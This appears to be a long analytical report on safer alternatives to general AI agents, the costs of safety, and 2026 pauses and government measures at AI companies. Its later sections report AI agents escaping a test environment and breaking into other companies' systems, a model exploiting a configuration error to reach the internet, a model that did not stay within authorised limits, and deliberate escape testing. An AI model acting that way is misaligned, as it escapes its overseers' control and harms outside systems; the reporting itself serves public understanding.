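- In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Its director, David Dalrymple, expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme moved £18 million from this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.
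- ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.
- By May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects.

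The programme now mostly protects other systems from AI and does less to supply a safer kind of AI. It ends in late 2027, and nobody yet knows whether its methods will work on large, widely used software.

### Tools instead of agents

A simpler proposal is to build AI for particular jobs and let people decide how to use the results. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a collection of specialised services, such as translation and circuit design, could do everything people want from a general agent. One of the services could develop new ones, so even AI research might be automated without any single system having broad, lasting goals.

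Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, turned a similar idea into a plan for regulation in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that a system strong in only one or two of these can remain a tool. He proposed limiting the computation used to train any one model to 10²⁷ operations, and also limiting how fast the model may run. Developers would face the strictest legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

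AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence for using narrow AI tools instead of general agents. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold is very good at one task and takes no action in the world. But narrow tools can still be harmful, as facial recognition shows, and AlphaFold's success doesn't prove that a collection of tools could do the work of a general agent.

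Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will not stay tools. His argument has two parts:

- **Agents are more useful.** A tool has to wait while a person reads its advice and decides what to do. An agent can act at once, so a firm that uses agents will outdo a competitor that uses tools, especially where speed matters.
- **Agents learn better.** A system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run or which calculation to do next gets more out of the same resources. Even somebody who only wants good predictions may therefore do better with an agent.

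Companies have behaved much as Branwen expected. They now train models by rewarding sequences of actions that solve a problem, and Bengio says most leading developers keep building agents under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026).

Bengio and Cohen reply to the second part in their paper. A predictor can help choose experiments without a preference for any particular result. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment for which both predict the same outcome can't help decide between them, but one for which they predict opposite outcomes can show which is wrong. A Scientist AI could calculate from its own probabilities that the second experiment would be more informative, and recommend it. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well as an agent on difficult research.

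The first part of Branwen's argument is harder to answer with a better design because it concerns what buyers want. A biologist may be content with a protein structure, but a manager who wants to save wages will prefer a system that does the whole job. Aguirre's plan deals with this by limiting what anyone may build, so it depends on governments to enforce the limits.

### Smaller, documented and public models

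Critics of large, secretly developed models often ask for models that outsiders can inspect. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that developers were collecting more text than they could document, and so could not know what prejudices or errors it contained. They recommended choosing and documenting the data carefully, even if that meant smaller models.

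The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the data, code and final weights of its Olmo models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has them can run it. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which is equally open and comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its training text covered more than 1,000 languages, and the developers left out websites whose owners had objected.

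These models meet the same need as commercial ones for many everyday tasks, such as summarising a document. They also let outsiders do research that companies might not do, such as LawZero's experiments on disturbed models, which used Olmo. The models' developers report results close to those of other open models of similar size, but the models are well behind frontier AI on hard problems, so a user who needs the best available help with programming or mathematics would give up a lot by choosing them.

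Documentation makes a model easier to study, but it doesn't prevent harm. Once developers publish the weights, they can't recall them, and a user can remove the safety training or build an agent around the model. Public ownership gives a government the control a company would have had, which critics of concentrated power may not consider an improvement.

### Systems that assist workers and groups

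Some economists object more to the goal AI developers have chosen than to how AI works. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, criticises the goal of building autonomous systems that match or exceed people. It argues that pursuing this goal concentrates power and neglects a more useful one, helping people with different knowledge work together. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes policies to support this alternative, including funding research on technology that complements workers, giving workers a say in how employers use it, and ending tax rules that favour machines over staff.

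The proposal to build AI that assists workers has better evidence than most, because researchers can test an assistant in an ordinary workplace. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced software that suggested replies. With the software, workers solved roughly 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most, while the most experienced workers gained little and gave slightly worse answers.

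AI can also assist groups. In a 2024 study, Google DeepMind researchers trained a language model to write statements that people with opposing political views could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This result does not show whether participants would make better decisions about a real law.

The support software learned from the conversations of the company's best workers, and a company could use the same records to train a system that replaces its workers. Whether software assists or replaces people therefore depends partly on the employer, who gives up possible savings by keeping the staff. An assistant can also run on a large company's frontier model, so it may not reduce opacity or concentrated control. Gains at one company do not show how jobs and wages would change if every company adopted such software.

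### What safety costs

"Alignment tax" is AI researchers' term for the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system do what people intend. It corresponds to the value lost plus the switching cost in the accounting rule used earlier. If the tax is close to zero, companies have little reason to avoid the safer design. As it rises, more companies will avoid that design unless the law or their customers require it.

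OpenAI measured one such tax in 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues trained its GPT-3 model on people's ratings of its answers, and the model then did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training back in recovered much of the loss. People also preferred answers from a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original with 175 billion, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to accept the loss. But the method rewards answers that people like, a practice Bengio wants to end.

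It is unknown how much performance or money a developer would give up by building a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues claim that the same constraints make it both accurate and safe, and that more computing power would make it safer. If so, the loss could be small. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design differ considerably from the standard way of training the best models, so a company that switched would give up methods it has spent years improving. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail could also roughly double the computing bill if it is as large as the agent it checks and each check takes as much computation as the action.

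Dalrymple and colleagues expect some guaranteed-safe methods to become cheaper with use. Thorough testing costs about the same for every new model, whereas developers can reuse a specification and the tools for checking it. If testing costs 10 per model, and verification costs 60 to set up plus 2 per model, verification is cheaper in total from the eighth model. This saving depends on the tools still working on new models, and most of it disappears if each new kind of AI needs a new world model.

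### How the proposals compare

"Untested" in the table marks claims that rest on argument alone.

| Proposal | Need it meets | Built and measured by late 2026 | What it gives up | Harm it may bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Prediction, research, checking agents | Theory and early experiments. Accuracy and safety at scale: untested | Acting without people or added code | Users may turn it into an agent |
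| Guaranteed-safe AI | Control of systems that people can describe exactly | Small verified programs that resisted attack. Guarantees for general-purpose AI: untested | Tasks nobody can specify, and the effort of proof | False confidence if the world model is wrong |
| Tool AI | Particular tasks under human direction | Successful tools such as AlphaFold. Tools as a full replacement for agents: untested | Speed, and savings on staff | Misuse, or conversion into agents |
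| Small, documented or public models | Everyday language tasks, research on AI | Working models that outsiders can inspect. Less concentration of power: untested | The best performance on hard problems | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Worker-assisting AI | Help with existing jobs and group decisions | Gains in one large workplace and in trials with groups. Effects on the whole economy: untested | Savings from replacing staff | Employers may use workers' data to replace them |

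Viable alternatives to general agents already exist for some uses. But nobody has a viable substitute for an agent that does a programmer's or researcher's whole job, if the buyer's aim is to do without the worker. A critic who thinks that aim is bad will say no substitute is needed, much as Cousins and colleagues called some uses of PFAS non-essential.

### Developing the substitute first

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They distinguished three kinds of risk-reducing technology. A *safety technology* makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, a *defensive technology* protects people from its effects, and a *substitute technology* provides similar benefits with less risk.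 Low-emission energy is their example of a substitute that governments have deliberately advanced.

A Scientist AI would be a safety technology when it checks an agent and a substitute when it does research in the agent's place. ARIA's verified software is mainly a defensive technology. Only a substitute lets people give up the risky product, so funding safety and defensive technologies may make agents both safer and easier to sell.

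Arthur's account of lock-in supports starting early on safer alternatives, because each year of investment in agents adds customers and software that depend on them. But it is hard to speed up only the safer technology. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, which would make the models better at formal reasoning. The models would be more useful for proving that software is secure, but they might also become more capable agents.

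### Underfunded or overtaken

Supporters of the safer designs say the designs lag behind mainly for lack of money. LawZero started with $30 million, in an industry that TRT World puts at roughly $1 trillion. Supporters can take some encouragement from the history of CFCs, whose producers brought out substitutes much faster than forecast once a treaty restricted CFCs. AI companies can tell Bengio to build a better system, as Agre's colleagues told him to write a better program, but building a frontier-scale model costs far more than paying a graduate student to write a program.

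Sceptics can point to ARIA, which had the money for specialised AI but decided not to spend it because general models were improving so fast. A rival design has to improve at least as fast as frontier AI to catch up. Branwen's argument suggests that if it catches up, somebody will turn it into an agent. The sceptics have the stronger case on what companies will do if left alone. There is much less evidence about what a well-funded Scientist AI could do, because nobody has built one.

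Even a small trial comparing a Scientist AI with an ordinary model would give the first estimate of the alignment tax. Researchers could train both on the same original sources with the same amount of computing, then measure how accurately each answers questions and how many harmful actions each detects. They could also ask programmers to turn both models into agents and compare how well the agents perform.

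Regulators could try technology forcing, as they did with car exhaust. Aguirre's limit on computation suits that approach because an inspector can count operations. A rule against "agency" would be much harder to enforce, since the same model may be a tool in one program and an agent in another.

### Pausing

Bengio also wants developers to stop making AI more capable for now. People would keep the models they already have but go without the new capabilities of the next generation, so a pause is not a substitute for those models. Under the accounting rule, the loss is the difference in value between the expected future models and the present ones. It could be small for somebody who uses AI to draft letters, and large for a patient whose disease a better model might have helped to cure.

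A pause can therefore be justified without any of the designs above, if it avoids enough harm. It would not remove the harms of existing models or produce a safer design by itself, but it would give LawZero and others time to train and test one before frontier AI advanced further. Companies might use that time to prepare their next agents, particularly if they knew when the pause would end.

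## What criticism has changed at the leading AI companies

Bengio had also signed an earlier call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023). Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published the letter, which asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The request did not cover models already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), so users would have kept access to them.

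More than 30,000 people signed the letter asking AI companies to pause, but the companies did not. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Governments did more than the companies after the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. President Biden then ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. The letter deserves only part of the credit, because the EU had proposed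 its law in 2021 and ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

### Asking for more, then for less

The institute asked for much more in its next major statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the call on 22 October 2025. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the campaign.

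These critics did name an alternative. Hardin (2026) writes for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that they wanted controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. They also had some evidence of public support. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. But no leading AI company accepted the prohibition, and neither the United States nor the EU enacted it.

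In July 2026 the companies' own employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing development in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The published list of signatories had 1,171 names at one point and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). It included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

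OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi cites a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, complaining that the letter was too soft. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

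The companies thus gave the most support to the letter that required the least of them. OpenAI had even helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' warnings are criticism in the sense used here, but the endorsements are weaker evidence that critics had changed the companies' views, because a company loses little by agreeing that governments should prepare for a slowdown.

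### Pledges, pauses and delays

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Years of warnings about AI had probably encouraged the company to make the pledge in 2023. The new condition suggests that competition was the main reason for dropping it.

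OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI wrote that it immediately paused some research use of its most capable models, and that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety policy.

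OpenAI disclosed the July incident a week before the employees published their letter, so the letter probably didn't cause the first halt. Earlier criticism may have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's safety policy already included a promise to stop development at a "critical" level of risk until it had better controls, and outsiders could hold the company to that promise.

A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI had by then barred internet access for frontier model training, so this pause, like the first, ended with a fix.

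Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Customers could use GPT-6.1 Sol instead, which was cheaper and less capable. The test results were the immediate cause, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The summer's incidents and the criticism that followed also meant that another failure would do more damage to OpenAI's reputation.

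### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. It also lists the obstacles to acting on the agreement, including competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

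Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, but it did slow some of its work that autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment with what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

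UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical report on the announcement.

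Sceptics doubt that this hurt Anthropic much. A software blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. In October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It released two other models ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The blogger does accept that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

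Several causes could explain this delay. Protecting the weights is a safety measure that also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. In his second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, often took more interest in the practice afterward. If he is right, critics can influence a company through the people it wants to hire. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set such an example, and that this pushes its rivals to go faster.

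### What governments required

The US government forced the clearest withdrawal of models already in use. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Anthropic later restored access. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. They took these steps because of what the models could do. Critics had warned of dangerous abilities for years but had not asked for these particular measures.

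On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In December the signatories agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep these promises, the result will be repair, since they may still build the same kind of AI at the same speed.

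Binding laws also aim mostly at repair. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish safety plans, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws limits the speed of development. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws urged the companies to work together to reduce the risks of their rush, so they evidently thought their own laws were not enough.

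| Change in 2026 | How long it lasted | Most likely main cause | Outcome | What users could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | No end date | Competition | A weaker promise of restriction | Not needed |
| Government holds back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Several weeks for Anthropic's | Official action on security | Withdrawal and restriction | Earlier models |
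| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Incident | Restriction, then repair | Models already on sale |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Incident | Restriction, then repair | Models already on sale |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | Internal tests after earlier incidents | Withdrawal before release | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Mixed | Restriction | Existing Claude models |
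| White House accord | Deadlines from December 2026 | Incidents and political pressure | Repair, if companies comply | Not needed |

None of these changes amounts to abolition. Most of the pauses affected models that customers did not have yet, so nobody depended on them, just as nobody depended on the American supersonic airliner. Users kept the older or less capable models, so a company could delay the next one without finding a substitute.

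### No substitute, or no truce

Customers may have no substitute for the product, and a company that stops may expect its rivals to continue. These two obstacles to slowing frontier AI are easy to confuse.

In a hypothetical case, two companies each earn 10 from sales. If one keeps building more capable agents while the other stops, the first gains a lead worth 5 and the other loses 5. If both continue, neither gains a lead. Each company that continues also creates a danger that costs each company 4. If somebody then invents a safer design that customers like just as much, a company that switches to it keeps all its sales.

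| One company's choice | Its result if the rival switches | Its result if the rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the safer design | 10 | 1 |
| Go on as before | 11 | 2 |

A company is better off by 1 if it goes on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go on and end up with 2 each, although each would have had 10 if both had switched. The race therefore continues even though customers have a substitute.

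The safer design still helps, because it lowers the penalty a government would need to stop both companies. Suppose that without the design, a company that stops keeps only 4 of its 10 in sales. Continuing is then better by 7, so the penalty must be more than 7. With the design, any penalty above 1 is enough. A common rule could be worth having even without the design, because the companies would get 4 each if both stopped and only 2 each if both continued.

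A guardrail or a Scientist AI could therefore be a good product and still leave the race as it is, or even speed it up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, including a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The Montreal Protocol dealt with both obstacles, because DuPont had new chemicals to sell and the trade restrictions made it harder for foreign producers to profit from the old ones.

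Fear of rivals is partly justified. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training. The releases show that one company's caution need not slow another, though not that Google took advantage of the delay, since the models must have been in preparation earlier. But rivalry is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to continue anyway. Support for a rule that would bind every company, itself included, would be better evidence of its sincerity.

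Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

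An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Hatz's review suggests why an international agreement would be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw limits as in their own interest. If a pause froze an American lead in AI, China might likewise see it as a way to preserve American dominance.

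### How AI becomes harder to restrain

Customers and investors now have a lot at stake. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion. Its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to UA.News. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. These figures measure different kinds of entrenchment. Revenue comes from models that people already use, so most of it would continue for a while if companies stopped training new ones. Share prices depend heavily on future improvements in models, so investors would lose money from a halt even if users lost nothing.

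The companies also depend on their own products. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If the company had to stop using Claude, its engineers would go back to slower ways of working, and they may be out of practice.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the same institute as Soares, so he starts from the view that governments may need to restrain it. He thinks society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and that the political influence of AI companies would be easier to reverse. He rates five developments "almost impossible" to reverse, his worst category, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

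Barnett's reason is that models are easy to copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it. Developers save many copies during training, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Withdrawing a model is harder to verify than withdrawing leaded petrol, because an inspector can check what service stations sell but may never find a disk that holds a copy of the model. He therefore wants governments to control training, which needs large data centres that are easier to find.

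Limits on training would also weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, developers would need a ninth of the original computation on the lowest estimate and 1/3,600 on the highest. A fixed limit such as Aguirre's would soon allow models it was meant to prevent. Governments would have to keep lowering it, or restrict research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive.

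Barnett would let people keep using existing models, provided these were not catastrophically dangerous, which would give users a fallback and reduce opposition. But the fallback becomes less acceptable if developers build a dangerous model before governments act, because authorities would then have to control its use as well as its training. He concludes that governments should track chips and develop ways to monitor them now, since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This uncertainty is a good reason for inexpensive preparations, much like Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible, but a weaker reason for an immediate halt, because it would have justified one at almost any time in the past few years.

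### The case against slowing down

The greatest harm from delay may be the loss of benefits that people never see. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he began as a biologist and moved to AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. If he is right, some patients who would have lived with faster progress would die during a pause. Nobody knows who these patients are, so no organisation speaks for them.

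As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth 100 units a year over the next fifty years, or 5,000 in total. A six-month delay would lose 50 units, or 1%. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that would destroy all the benefits by about one percentage point or more. The larger people think the danger is, the more easily they will believe a delay could do this. The calculation also counts a later gain to one person as making up for an earlier loss to another, and a patient who dies during the delay could reasonably reject that.

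Others object to who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in response to Amodei's essay that officials with the power to stop AI would need as much watching as the AI. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write rules that shut out new competitors. This is Yandle's pattern again, with Anthropic as a possible bootlegger. A rule limited to frontier companies would spare most small firms but could still make it harder for one to reach the frontier.

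A delay also does not improve safety if developers waste it or less careful rivals use it to catch up. OpenAI's September pause is modest evidence that the time can be useful. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown faults that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these faults before it resumed training. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.
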